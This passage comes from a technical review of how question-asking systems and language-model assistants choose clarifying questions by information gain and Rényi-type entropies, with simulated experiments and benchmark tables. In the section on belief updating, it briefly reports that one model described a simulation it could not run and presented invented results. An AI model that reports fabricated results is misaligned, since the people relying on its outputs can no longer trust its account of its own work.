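A stricter threshold prevents this but requires more questions. If the designer sets the order-1 threshold at the entropy of an 80:20 split between two dishes, the leading dish needs a probability of about 0.93 to meet it when the remaining probability is spread evenly. Marghi and colleagues advise against using an order far below 1 in the stopping rule in a case like this.

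### The Momentum term

To make the system explore, Marghi and colleagues add a bonus called Momentum to each question's score. It averages a measure of how the probabilities change over all the rounds so far. For a question about a single dish and an order r below 1, their formula gives each round a value of

ln(1/p before) + (r/(1 − r)) × ln(1/p after)

where the two probabilities are the dish's before and after a question about it. Both terms are larger for unlikely dishes. At order 0 only the first term remains, so the bonus is 3.00 for ramen, 0.80 for curry and 0.69 for lasagne. The entropy part of the score is the same for every question at order 0, because fallible answers eliminate nothing. The bonus alone therefore decides, and the assistant asks about ramen first.

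The bonus depends on how improbable a dish is, whether or not asking about it would be useful. A dish with a probability of one in a million would get a bonus of 13.8. Marghi and colleagues limit this effect by reducing the weight on Momentum to zero as answers accumulate. They also argue formally that Momentum never lowers the chance that the question about the true hypothesis outranks a question about a more probable rival. That result doesn't show how large the benefit is, or how much harm exploring does when the prior is right.

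A very low order can encourage exploration even without Momentum. In the example above, the ramen question ranks first with plain Rényi entropy of order 0.05. At order 0.1 the lasagne question is narrowly ahead, and at order 1 its score is five times that of the ramen question.

### Tests with simulated users

In the first test, the system had to identify one of 30 candidates from noisy numerical evidence. Marghi and colleagues compared their method with random selection and five published rules, including one based on mutual information. They used three kinds of prior:

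- With a uniform prior, the new method did about as well as mutual information.
- With a supportive prior, which favoured the true candidate, the two were again similar.
- With an adversarial prior, which made the true candidate unlikely, the new method was faster and more accurate than all the others.

As the order rose, the method's results approached those of always asking about the likeliest candidates.

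In the second test, which concerned preferences, Marghi and colleagues built profiles of diners from a dataset of Chicago restaurants, then simulated yes-or-no answers to find which of 80 restaurants each diner had in mind. A conventional diner wanted somewhere similar to past choices, while an adventurous diner wanted somewhere new, so the adventurous diner's profile was misleading. Speed is one divided by the number of rounds of questions.

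| Method | Question order | Stopping order | Momentum | Conventional diner: accuracy, speed | Adventurous diner: accuracy, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | – | – | – | 85.29%, 0.0500 | 57.88%, 0.0104 |
| Mutual information | 1 | Infinite | No | 92.03%, 0.1400 | 74.57%, 0.0172 |
| New method, fixed orders | 1 | 1 | Yes | 92.10%, 0.1400 | 75.72%, 0.0185 |
| New method, varying orders | 0 rising to 1 | 0 rising to 1 | Yes | 92.51%, 0.1600 | 80.73%, 0.0189 |

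Marghi and colleagues report average gains of 8% in accuracy and 10% in speed across 50 simulated diners. Those figures match the results for the adventurous diner, where varying the order improves on mutual information by 8.3% in accuracy and 9.9% in speed. For the conventional diner, accuracy rises by only 0.5%, and the number of rounds falls from about seven to about six.

Even the best method needed about 53 rounds for the adventurous diner, compared with 58 for mutual information, and few people would answer that many questions to choose a restaurant.

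The varying orders also performed better in a simulated typing task. A brain-computer interface inferred which letter a person wanted from brain signals recorded from ten people, using a language model's predictions as the prior. One target word was "convalesce", to whose letters the language model might well assign low probabilities.

### What the gain is due to

For the adventurous diner, the version with Momentum and fixed orders is only 1.15 percentage points more accurate than mutual information. Letting the orders rise from 0 to 1 adds another 5.01 points. Most of the gain in speed, however, comes from the change from mutual information to the version with fixed orders. One possible explanation is that the changing orders might account for the gain in accuracy and Momentum for the gain in speed.

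The comparison can't support that conclusion, because any two rows differ in more than one way. Moving from mutual information to fixed orders adds Momentum and changes the stopping rule. Moving from fixed to varying orders changes the order in the question score, the stopping rule and Momentum. A stopping order near 0 keeps the entropy high, so the system doesn't stop early, which could raise accuracy whatever questions it asks. The fixed-order row is also puzzling, because the published Momentum formula has no finite value at order 1 for a question about a single restaurant.

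Marghi and colleagues varied the question order and the weight on Momentum in the 30-candidate simulation while keeping the usual stopping rule. They report that adjusting both can improve speed and accuracy together, but they give no separate figure for the effect of the order. Part of the gain may also come from choosing the settings on the same diners used to test them, since they describe no separate group for that choice.

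The comparison also leaves out a simpler method. A designer who distrusts a profile can flatten the prior before asking anything. If the assistant in the ramen example averaged its prior with a uniform one, ramen would start at 0.19, and the assistant would reach it on the third question instead of the fifth using ordinary expected information gain. Until someone compares Momentum with a flattened prior, the restaurant results are better evidence that misleading priors do harm than that Rényi entropy is the right way to correct for them.

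### Which conditional Rényi entropy?

As noted earlier, the way a system combines the Rényi entropies left by different answers can decide whether a question has negative value. Hirche (2020), in *Rényi Bounds on Information Combining*, compares four definitions of the combined figure, called the conditional Rényi entropy:

- The plain average is the definition that Marghi and colleagues use.
- Jizba and Arimitsu's definition subtracts the entropy of the answer from the joint entropy of the answer and the hypothesis.
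- Arimoto's and Hayashi's definitions use the averaging rules introduced with the Sharma-Mittal family.

A question's value is never negative under Arimoto's or Hayashi's definition, but it can be under the other two. The table gives scores at order 2 for two questions. The first is the earlier question about 20 dishes, which either identifies the leading dish or leaves all 20 equally likely. The second concerns whether the user cares most about speed, with a starting probability of 0.75, or health, with 0.25. A quarter of the time, the answer proves that it is speed. Otherwise, the probability of speed falls to 0.67.

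| Definition | 20 dishes | Speed or health |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.25 | +0.03 |
| Jizba and Arimitsu | +0.60 | −0.04 |
| Arimoto | +0.26 | +0.05 |
| Hayashi | +0.60 | +0.06 |

Marghi and colleagues assume that their conditional entropy never rises when the system adds a query. The plain average guarantees this only for orders up to 1, but the restaurant settings stay within that range.

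Rubboli and colleagues show how three of these definitions are related. If H(a) is the entropy left by answer a, they all have the form

(1/t) × ln Σ P(a) exp(t × H(a))

The plain average is the limit as t approaches 0. At order 2, t is −0.5 for Arimoto's rule and −1 for Hayashi's. A more negative t gives more weight to answers that leave little uncertainty, so the 20-dish question does better under Hayashi's rule than under Arimoto's.

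Fehr and Berens (2014), in *On the Conditional Rényi Entropy*, also prove that under Arimoto's rule an answer can lower the entropy by at most the number of bits it contains, so a yes-or-no answer is never worth more than one bit. Of the definitions they considered, only Arimoto's has both this limit and the guarantee against negative value. *Conditional Rényi entropy and the relationships between Rényi capacities* (2020) proves a guarantee against negative value for continuous quantities, which a robot needs when its hypotheses are reward weights.

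Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *Kolmogorov–Nagumo Mean Frameworks for Conditional Entropy*, review a general method that writes the entropy as an increasing function of another quantity, averages that quantity over the answers, and then converts the average back to an entropy. Under this method, questions are guaranteed never to have negative value if and only if the averaged quantity is concave. One version for the Sharma-Mittal family averages Σ p^r and applies the degree only afterwards, so the degree cannot change which question ranks first. A designer who wants the degree to express how much certainty matters needs a different rule.

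Some researchers choose Rényi entropy simply because it is easier to compute. *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model* (Girgin, Pignat and colleagues, 2020) has a robot arm request demonstrations where its uncertainty is highest. The method represents this uncertainty with mixtures of Gaussian distributions, for which Rényi entropy of order 2 has an exact formula but Shannon entropy does not. *Rényi Entropy Bounds on the Active Learning Cost-Performance Tradeoff* (Jamali, Tulino and colleagues, 2020) uses Arimoto's version of Rényi entropy to bound how accurate a classifier can be after a given number of label requests, not to choose the requests. Neither paper is about preferences.

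### When people answer less consistently than assumed

Suppose speed and health are equally likely, and the assistant assumes that each answer is correct with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7. It stops asking once it is at least 95% confident, which happens when one side leads by two answers. It then calculates a confidence of 98.8%, but it will be right only 84.5% of the time, and more questions would have improved its accuracy.

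A wrong answer model can also lead the assistant to choose the wrong question. Suppose it assumes that users answer a question in words correctly 90% of the time and a comparison of dishes correctly 80% of the time. It will choose the question in words, because it expects 0.53 bits from that question and 0.28 bits from the comparison. If users misunderstand the wording and answer correctly only 65% of the time, the question provides 0.07 bits, a quarter of what the comparison would have provided.

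Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, address this problem by planning for a worst case. They imagine an opponent who knows the system's policy for choosing questions and picks the true joint probabilities of hypotheses and answers to make the answers as uninformative as possible. Both the prior and the answer model may therefore be wrong. An unrestricted opponent could make the answers unrelated to the truth and every question worthless, so they limit how far the true probabilities may be from the assumed ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the questions the system might ask.

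Maximizing the worst-case information, with a penalty in place of the fixed budget, leads to a score called Sibson's mutual information:

(r/(r − 1)) × ln Σ over a of [Σ over h of p(h) P(a | h)^r]^(1/r)

where a runs over the answers and h over the hypotheses. The order r is between 0 and 1, and a larger budget means a lower order. As r approaches 1, the score becomes expected information gain. As r approaches 0, every question's score falls to zero. If all hypotheses start equally likely, the score equals the reduction in Rényi entropy of order r under Arimoto's rule. Distrust of the answer model is therefore a reason for an order below 1, whereas the plankton experiments suggested that people's choices fit an order of 4 or more.

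For orders close to 1, the score is approximately the expected information gain minus (1 − r)/2 times the variance of the information gained. It therefore favours questions whose benefit is steady. For example, with speed and health equally likely, the assistant might offer one of these comparisons:

- A forced choice between the omelette and the stew, which users get right 90% of the time.
- The same choice with a third option, "no strong preference". Half the users take that option whichever hypothesis is true, and the others always answer correctly.

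The forced choice has the higher expected information gain, 0.368 nats to 0.347. At order 0.5, the version with "no strong preference" as a third option scores higher, 0.288 to 0.223. A wrong answer to the forced choice moves the assistant's beliefs away from the truth, while "no strong preference" leaves them unchanged.

By the same derivation, the assistant should also change how it applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the answer under each hypothesis to the power r before multiplying by the prior. At order 0.5, an answer that the assistant assumes is 90% reliable counts as if it were 75% reliable. The table shows results for an assistant that stops asking at 95% confidence when the true reliability is 70%.

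| Assistant's method | Lead needed to stop | Confidence | Actual accuracy | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.9, usual update | 2 | 98.8% | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| Assumes 0.9, update at order 0.5 | 3 | 96.4% | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| Assumes 0.7, usual update | 4 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 9.3 |

If users really are 90% reliable, as the original model assumes, the cautious update takes 3.7 questions on average instead of 2.4.

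Discounting the answers to compensate for a bad answer model also makes a misleading prior harder to correct, because the prior keeps its full strength. In the ramen example, the assistant would need eight "no" answers, instead of four, to reach the same probabilities. A designer therefore has to decide whether to distrust the answer model or the prior.

### What the robust-design experiments show

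Abdulsamad and colleagues tested their method on two simulated problems, with 10,000 experiments each. In the first, the system estimated a straight line and assumed Gaussian noise, but the real noise had more extreme values. The second was an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two variants by assigning participants to one or the other. The system assumed a fixed success rate for each variant, but the actual rate varied from one experiment to the next. The second problem more closely resembles learning from users who are less consistent than expected.

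The usual update was badly overconfident in both problems, and lowering the order made the confidence levels more accurate. The table shows the average error of the estimates under the cautious update, for random designs and for the designs with the best robust scores.

| Order | Line, random designs | Line, best designs | A/B test, random designs | A/B test, best designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
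| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the straight line, the order hardly mattered once the designs were good. In the A/B test, an order of 0.115 cut the error by a third. Part of that reduction came from the update, since the error also fell with random designs. The robust score also led to better experiments. At order 0.115, its best designs had 21% less error than random ones, compared with 3% at order 1.

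Too much caution increased the error in a version of the A/B test with 100 participants. The standard score assigned 41 of them to the first variant and had an error of 0.106. The robust score assigned all 100 to the second variant at two different orders. The error fell to 0.071 at order 0.147, but rose to 0.120 at the more cautious order of 0.011. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the order as a judgement about how far to trust the model, and leave open how to adjust it as data come in.

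*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) keeps Shannon entropy and adds robustness through how it rates decisions. An expert names the variables that might shift, such as a patient's cholesterol reading, and the method considers shifts up to a set size. It rates each decision by its worst outcome under those shifts, then chooses the data expected to most reduce the Shannon entropy over which decision rates best. In a simulation with three possible decisions, this method beat five alternatives on both average and worst outcomes. An earlier method that ignored such shifts could quickly assign high confidence to decisions that were vulnerable to them.

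A dinner assistant could use the same idea to find a dish that still works if cooking takes 15 minutes longer than planned. But neither of these robust-design papers tests preferences, and the 2026 papers on conditional entropy are purely mathematical. A designer can also reduce the need to plan for the worst case by measuring how consistent users' preferences are. Repeating a few comparisons, as in the study where people judged the same chatbot responses three days apart, gives an estimate of random error, but would miss mistakes that users repeat.

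## Language models that choose questions by information gain

Until now, a designer has supplied the hypotheses, the candidate questions and the probability of each answer. But people tell a conversational assistant what they want in sentences, and nobody can list every possible sentence in advance. An assistant built on a language model must itself propose descriptions of what the user might want, propose questions, and predict how someone who fits each description would answer. These predictions provide the probabilities it needs to compute an entropy.

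Earlier systems avoided part of the work of choosing questions by information gain, according to Choudhury and colleagues. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues prompted a language model to ask people about their preferences and let it choose the questions. That year, Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues started from a fixed list of items, had the model judge whether each item would get a yes or a no, and chose the question with the lowest expected entropy after the answer. In 2024, Kunal Handa and colleagues used a language model to name relevant features and a Bradley–Terry model to learn how much each one mattered. BED-LLM, the 2025 system from Choudhury and colleagues, needs no fixed list and allows for answers that are hard to predict.

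### How BED-LLM chooses a question

At each turn, the system goes through five steps:

1. **Propose hypotheses.** The language model writes a varied list of candidates that fit the conversation so far. The system aims for at least 15 in Twenty Questions and at least five when learning film preferences.
2. **Check them against past answers.** For each candidate, the model gives the probability of every answer the user has already given. If any of these is below 0.2, the system rejects the candidate. It treats the survivors as equally likely.
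3. **Propose questions.** The model writes 15 candidate questions in Twenty Questions, or eight about films. Each has a short list of possible answers.
4. **Predict the answers.** For every pair of hypothesis and question, the system reads the probability of each answer from the model's output probabilities where it can.
5. **Score and ask.** The system computes each question's expected information gain and asks the best one. It then keeps the hypotheses that fit the reply and generates new ones.

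For example, the dinner assistant might have four hypotheses and consider asking, "Would a 40-minute recipe be all right?"

| Hypothesis | Probability of "yes" | Bayes' rule after "yes" | BED-LLM after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to eat soon after work | 0.1 | 0.05 | Rejected |
| Is training for a race | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Is bored with the usual dishes | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Is cooking for small children | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

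The average probability of "yes" is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the assistant knew which hypothesis was true, an average of 0.68 bits would remain. The question therefore scores 0.32 bits.

The last two columns differ because the score assumes an update by Bayes' rule, but the system then filters its hypotheses and resets them to equal probabilities. The reset discards the evidence that the user is more likely to be training for a race than cooking for children. Filtering also makes mistakes harder to recover from. If a user gives an answer that has a probability of 0.1 under the true hypothesis, the system rejects that hypothesis and rejects it again at every later turn.

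Choudhury and colleagues filter out guesses that contradict earlier answers, which language models often make. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the mystery person was male, but still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after the next question. Models also repeat the same guesses. When the researchers drew 200 separate guesses about a famous person, most named the same few people. Asking for the whole list at once, and for variety in it, produces a wider range.

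A small sample of hypotheses may be enough to rank questions. In one game, researchers scored five questions using different numbers of hypotheses, and ten hypotheses produced the same ranking as 85.

BED-LLM could instead predict the user's answer first and then ask the model which hypotheses would fit it. Both orders would give the same score if the model's probabilities were coherent, but a language model's probabilities are not. The order also determines whether the system measures entropy over answers or over hypotheses. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the model's probabilities for it are easy to read and interpret. A hypothesis such as a film profile is a paragraph, and much of the uncertainty about its text is about wording.

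### Results in Twenty Questions

The targets in the tests were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. The system asking the questions was given only the category, while a second copy of the language model was given the target and answered them. The table gives the percentage of targets identified within 20 questions, averaged over six models.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
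|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model for a question | 35.8 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| Prompt it to reason first (chain of thought) | 43.7 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| Split the hypotheses most evenly | 74.5 | 52.2 | 39.7 |
| BED-LLM | 85.5 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BED-LLM, scoring by answer entropy alone | 76.2 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| BED-LLM, with the model picking the question | 50.2 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| BED-LLM, predicting answers first, then hypotheses | 60.5 | 38.7 | 27.5 |
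| BED-LLM, without filtering | 33.3 | 29.3 | 17.8 |

BED-LLM did best with every model in every category. Across all 18 combinations, it identified an average of 71% of targets, compared with 55% for even splits and 30% for plain prompting. Each result has a standard error of up to five percentage points, but the advantage over even splits is consistent.

The variants in the lower half of the table show where the gains come from. Scoring questions by the entropy of the answer, without subtracting the noise, lowers performance by 13 points on average. Removing the filter lowers it by 44 points, which leaves the system slightly worse than plain prompting even though it still maximizes expected information gain. Part of that loss comes from worse guesses rather than worse questions, because the system also draws its final guess from its list of hypotheses. The comparison with plain prompting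 has the same problem, so the comparison with even splits, where both methods use the filter, isolates the effect of question choice better.

BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play all 100 animal games with one 72-billion-parameter model, while plain prompting took 26 minutes. Predicting hypotheses from answers took 41 hours. Subtracting the noise added no measurable time, because the system needs the same answer probabilities with or without this step.

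### Five questions about films

For the preference test, Choudhury and colleagues took 200 people's film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 model summarise each person's taste in a paragraph. A language model then played the user. The system asked five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". After each answer it recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5.

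An even-split rule makes little sense here because people with the same taste may answer differently. The researchers therefore compared BED-LLM with plain prompting and with scoring by answer entropy. BED-LLM's recommendations got the highest ratings, although its lead over prompting was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Scoring by answer entropy was no better than prompting, probably because it gives high scores to irrelevant questions with unpredictable answers, like the earlier one about thrash metal.

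BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. This is encouraging because real users will not answer exactly as the questioner predicts. But the same model simulated the user and rated the films, and its answers followed a written profile. A person may have a less clear idea of their taste and may contradict it.

### When an even split is enough

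In the guessing game, where all dishes were equally likely and every answer was correct, Shannon entropy favoured even splits. It still does if errors are equally common for every question. With an error rate ε, and a probability p that the correct answer is "yes", a yes-or-no question scores

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H is the Shannon entropy of the two answers. The subtracted noise is then the same for every question, so the best question is still the one with p closest to 0.5.

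When hypotheses have unequal probabilities, a question that divides them evenly by number may not divide the probability evenly. Suppose four dishes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A question that separates the first two from the last two scores 0.72 bits, while a question about the first dish alone scores 0.88 bits. BED-LLM treats its hypotheses as equally likely, so dividing them evenly by number also divides the probability evenly.

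Error rates matter more when they vary between questions. With 20 equally likely dishes, "Is it hearty?" might divide them 10 to 10, but people disagree about what counts as hearty, so 20% of answers are wrong. "Is it a soup?" might divide them 5 to 15, with only 2% of answers wrong. The expected information gain is 0.28 bits for the first question and 0.69 bits for the second, but a rule that favors even splits would choose the first.

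### Better questions without better play

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied question choice in a version of the game Battleship. One player, the Captain, must sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board with at most 40 shots, and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a second player who sees the board. The paper measures uncertainty as the Shannon entropy of the hidden board. The system samples many possible boards, translates each question into a short Python program, and runs the program on every sampled board to find the probability of "yes".

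The researchers assumed that every question had a 10% chance of being answered incorrectly. Maximizing expected information gain therefore meant choosing the candidate question that came closest to dividing the total probability of the boards in half. The maximum possible gain from a question was 0.531 bits.

Forty-two people played 126 games, and each automated Captain played 54 games on the same boards. Choosing the best of up to ten proposed questions raised the information gain by as much as 0.227 bits per question, to 94.2% of the maximum. For Llama-4-Scout, a small model, the share of questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2%.

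But better questions alone hardly improved play. The researchers scored targeting from 0 to 1 by combining how many shots hit with how many ship squares the Captain found. Asking more informative questions raised this score by only 0.021 to 0.026 for Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o. Adding Bayesian rules for where to shoot, and for when to ask instead of shooting, raised the score from 0.367 to 0.764 for Llama-4-Scout and from 0.450 to 0.782 for GPT-4o. Both then beat human players in more than 80% of comparisons on the same boards. GPT-5, which scored 0.716 without help, did not benefit significantly from the rules for choosing questions and shots.

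Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models could not use the extra information to choose good shots. An assistant could likewise ask an excellent question about dinner and then ignore part of the answer when it picks a recipe.

The study also tested how accurately 15 language models answered questions about a board they could see. When models answered directly, their accuracy ranged from near chance to about the human level of 92.5%. Having them reason and write code before answering raised accuracy by 14.7 points on average, and from 75.2% to 90.9% for GPT-4.1. If errors are random and equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, GPT-4.1's improvement raises the maximum information in each answer from 0.19 bits to 0.56 bits. Models had particular trouble with questions that depended on earlier conversation, as clarifying questions often do.

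### Learning from other users

An assistant can learn how preferences tend to go together before it meets a user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced CAPE, which learns these patterns from complete profiles of other users. If people who want detailed explanations usually also want worked examples, a user's answer about one is also evidence about the other.

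CAPE measures uncertainty about how a user wants a response written. Each task has 15 possible criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and a user typically cares about two to four of them. The system asks about five criteria, predicts the rest, and passes the whole profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

The experiments covered medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. The researchers held back 20% of the problems for testing. They scored responses from 0 (generic) to 100 (written with the user's full profile).

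| Method | Medical | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a language model to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Train it to ask by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Ask nothing, use average preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averages 80.8, compared with 68.5 for reinforcement learning. Using average preferences scores 75.5 without asking anything, so CAPE's five questions add about five points. Only part of that gain comes from choosing the questions well, because CAPE closed 24% of the remaining gap with adaptive questions and 21% with random ones. Adaptive selection saved about one question per user. Without the learned links between preferences, results stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked.

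The version of CAPE behind these results uses linear regression and scores a question by how much the answer should reduce the variance of the predictions for the other criteria. Bose and colleagues call this score information gain, though it does not use Shannon entropy. For some datasets, they may have used a simpler rule, which asks about the most uncertain criterion, since they picked whichever worked better on validation data. Another version of CAPE sorts users into types and measures the Shannon entropy over those types.

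If the system must state a number for each criterion and the loss is the squared error, variance is the lowest expected loss it can achieve. CAPE's score is therefore the value of information for completing a profile. The simulated users answered briefly and consistently, so the results don't show how well CAPE works when users make mistakes.

### Uncertainty about the answer to a query

CAPE and BED-LLM measure uncertainty about the user, whereas *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, August 2026) measures disagreement among language models. Its system gives a user's query to five models, groups their answers by meaning, and computes the Shannon entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero if all five answers mean the same thing. Otherwise, the query may need clarifying.

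This disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty about preferences. When a user asks what to cook, five models might all suggest pasta even though it is unclear whether the user cares about speed, health or novelty. The models might also give five different boiling times for a goose egg, when the user's wish is clear and asking the user a question would not resolve the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues recognise that some queries with conflicting answers need no clarification, and that some with consistent answers do. They therefore have one language model separately judge whether the query lacks essential information, and another settle any conflict between that judgement and the entropy of the answers. On their main benchmark, models trained on labels from entropy alone recognised unclear queries with 74.6% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for labels from the model's judgement alone. Combining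 the two sources raised accuracy to 79.6%.

To choose a question, the system generates three candidates and simulates one reply to each. The five models answer the query again with each reply included, and the system picks the question whose reply makes their answers agree most. This score is the entropy reduction for one reply rather than an average over possible replies. A question can also score well without revealing much about what matters to the user. For example, asking someone who wants gift ideas which shop they will use might make the models agree, even if the user mainly cares about pleasing a particular friend.

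The researchers used this process to create about 10,000 training examples, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make the decision itself. The main baseline was ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples. The table shows how often each system correctly decided whether a query needed clarifying. The last two columns show how often a question asked about the right missing detail, for versions trained with and without the entropy-based choice of question. Neither version included the final stage of reinforcement learning.

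| Benchmark | ClariLM, decision | CLAIM, decision | Right detail, with entropy-based choice | Right detail, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM test set | 81.3% | 81.9% | 55.2% | 43.1% |
| IN3 | 89.7% | 87.0% | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| CLAMBER | 64.2% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 45.0% |

CLAIM is about as accurate as ClariLM with far less training data, and choosing questions by entropy clearly helps. But almost any other entropy would have led to the same choices. The five models' answers can form only seven patterns of agreement, from all the same to all different. Majorization, described earlier, puts these patterns in a single order from most to least concentrated, so every Sharma-Mittal entropy ranks them the same way, apart from ties. The threshold for asking is an entropy of 0.45, and a single dissenting answer gives 0.50 in natural logarithms, so the entropy test only checks whether all five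 models agree.

### Can language models update their own beliefs?

BED-LLM keeps belief updating outside the language model because the model did it badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested whether newer models still need this help, starting with whether their probabilities were consistent. Asked in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, even though the second event can't be more likely than the first. For most combinations of model and test, more than half the cases had inconsistencies of this kind. When the model's earlier answers were in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for another model, Gemma.

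The researchers then compared the models' beliefs with those given by Bayes' rule in two settings. The first was Twenty Questions with 40 animals. The correct update there was calculated from each model's own answer probabilities, so the test measured consistency rather than accuracy. The second was ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory in which a system runs experiments to identify one of eight proteins. Its rules specify every probability, so there is a correct belief after each result.

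Models that answered without first reasoning did poorly in both settings. By the end, they gave the true hypothesis at least 30 percentage points less probability than a system that updated correctly and chose its own experiments. In one example with four proteins, the correct probabilities for the two leading candidates were 0.967 and 0.033, but Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357.

With reasoning turned on, the same model got the example exactly right, and it matched the correct system throughout the simpler version of ProteinWorld. In Twenty Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, where no simple formula gives the probabilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it could not run and reported invented results. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

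Filbry and colleagues also compared BED-LLM with a single prompt on three recent open-weight models. The prompt told the model to list up to ten possible animals, write up to ten questions, calculate the information gain of each question and ask the best one. The single prompt did as well as BED-LLM, and better at some stages of the game. Both methods use information gain to choose questions, so the result isn't evidence against that measure. It suggests that recent reasoning models can carry out the procedure, or something equally good, on their own.

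The comparison covered only animals, the category in which BED-LLM had done best with older models. Animals have stable, well-known properties, but a model can't look up what a particular user wants. No one has tested whether the single prompt would also match BED-LLM on film preferences.

### Would another entropy ask better questions?

None of these studies tests Shannon entropy against other entropies from the Sharma-Mittal family. Choudhury and colleagues compare information gain with answer entropy, and Grand and colleagues compare it with questions that a model chose unaided. Bose and colleagues come closest by using variance, but they don't report a comparison with Shannon entropy on the same task.

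Such a test would need no further calls to the language model. The four answer probabilities that gave the 40-minute question 0.32 bits under Shannon entropy also give it 0.10 under Quadratic entropy and 0.20 under Error entropy. Twenty Questions would be a weak test because its answers are mostly clear and BED-LLM treats the hypotheses as equally likely. Under those conditions, every entropy of degree below 2 favours an even split. With film or food preferences, there would be more room for the measures to favour different questions.

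For the models in these experiments, errors in the probabilities probably mattered more than the choice of entropy would have. Removing BED-LLM's filter hurt performance over three times as much as leaving the noise out of its score. In the protein example, Gemma's beliefs without reasoning have a Shannon entropy of 0.94 bits instead of the correct 0.21. Quadratic entropy would be about seven times too high and Error entropy about 11 times, so a system using any of the three could waste a question on something almost settled. As models get better at updating their beliefs, these errors shrink, and the choice of entropy could account for more of the remaining error.

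Writing hypotheses as sentences creates one problem that does depend on which entropy is used. A language model may describe the same want in several ways, such as "in a hurry", "short of time" and "needs dinner fast". Suppose the dinner assistant gives speed a probability of 0.5, health 0.3 and novelty 0.2. It can ask either "Does speed matter most?" or "Does health matter most?", and the user always answers correctly. The table shows the effect of dividing the 0.5 for speed equally among five wordings.

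| Entropy | Speed question, one wording | Health question, one wording | Speed question, five wordings | Health question, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon (bits) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Quadratic | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The Shannon scores stay the same because the five wordings predict the same answers. Quadratic entropy counts the wordings as separate hypotheses that neither question can distinguish, and it now ranks the health question higher. Shannon entropy therefore has a practical advantage when a language model writes the hypotheses. Value of information has the same advantage, because the best dish is the same under all five wordings.

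Neither score helps if the extra wordings also distort the probabilities. BED-LLM gives every hypothesis equal weight, so five wordings of speed and one each of health and novelty would raise the probability of speed from 0.5 to 0.71. A designer can reduce the problem by grouping hypotheses that would lead the assistant to act the same way. Choudhury and colleagues similarly advise measuring an software-writing assistant's uncertainty about what the program should output, since many different programs produce the same result.

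## Deciding whether to ask at all

So far the assistant has asked the best of its candidate questions, but even that one may not be worth the user's time. The assistant can't decide this with an entropy, which scores questions in bits, because there is no fixed rate for converting bits into minutes.

In the dinner example, "Are you short of time tonight?" scored 0.53 bits, and that score doesn't depend on how much a wrong choice matters. The answer lowers the chance of cooking the wrong kind of dish from 0.50 to 0.28. If a wrong dinner is as bad for the user as losing ten minutes, the answer is worth 0.22 × 10, or 2.2 minutes. Giving it takes perhaps ten seconds, so the assistant should ask. But if the assistant is only choosing a snack, and a wrong snack is as bad as losing 30 seconds, the answer is worth 6.6 seconds and the assistant should choose without asking.

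### Stopping rules

Designers mostly use one of three rules:

- The assistant asks a fixed number of questions and then acts.
- It asks until its entropy falls below a threshold, or until one hypothesis is probable enough.
- It asks only if the best question's value of information exceeds what the question costs the user.

Asking a fixed number of questions takes no account of the user's answers. Asking until the assistant's uncertainty falls below a threshold does, but it doesn't consider whether another question would help. If the user has no idea what they want for dinner, the assistant stays uncertain and keeps asking.

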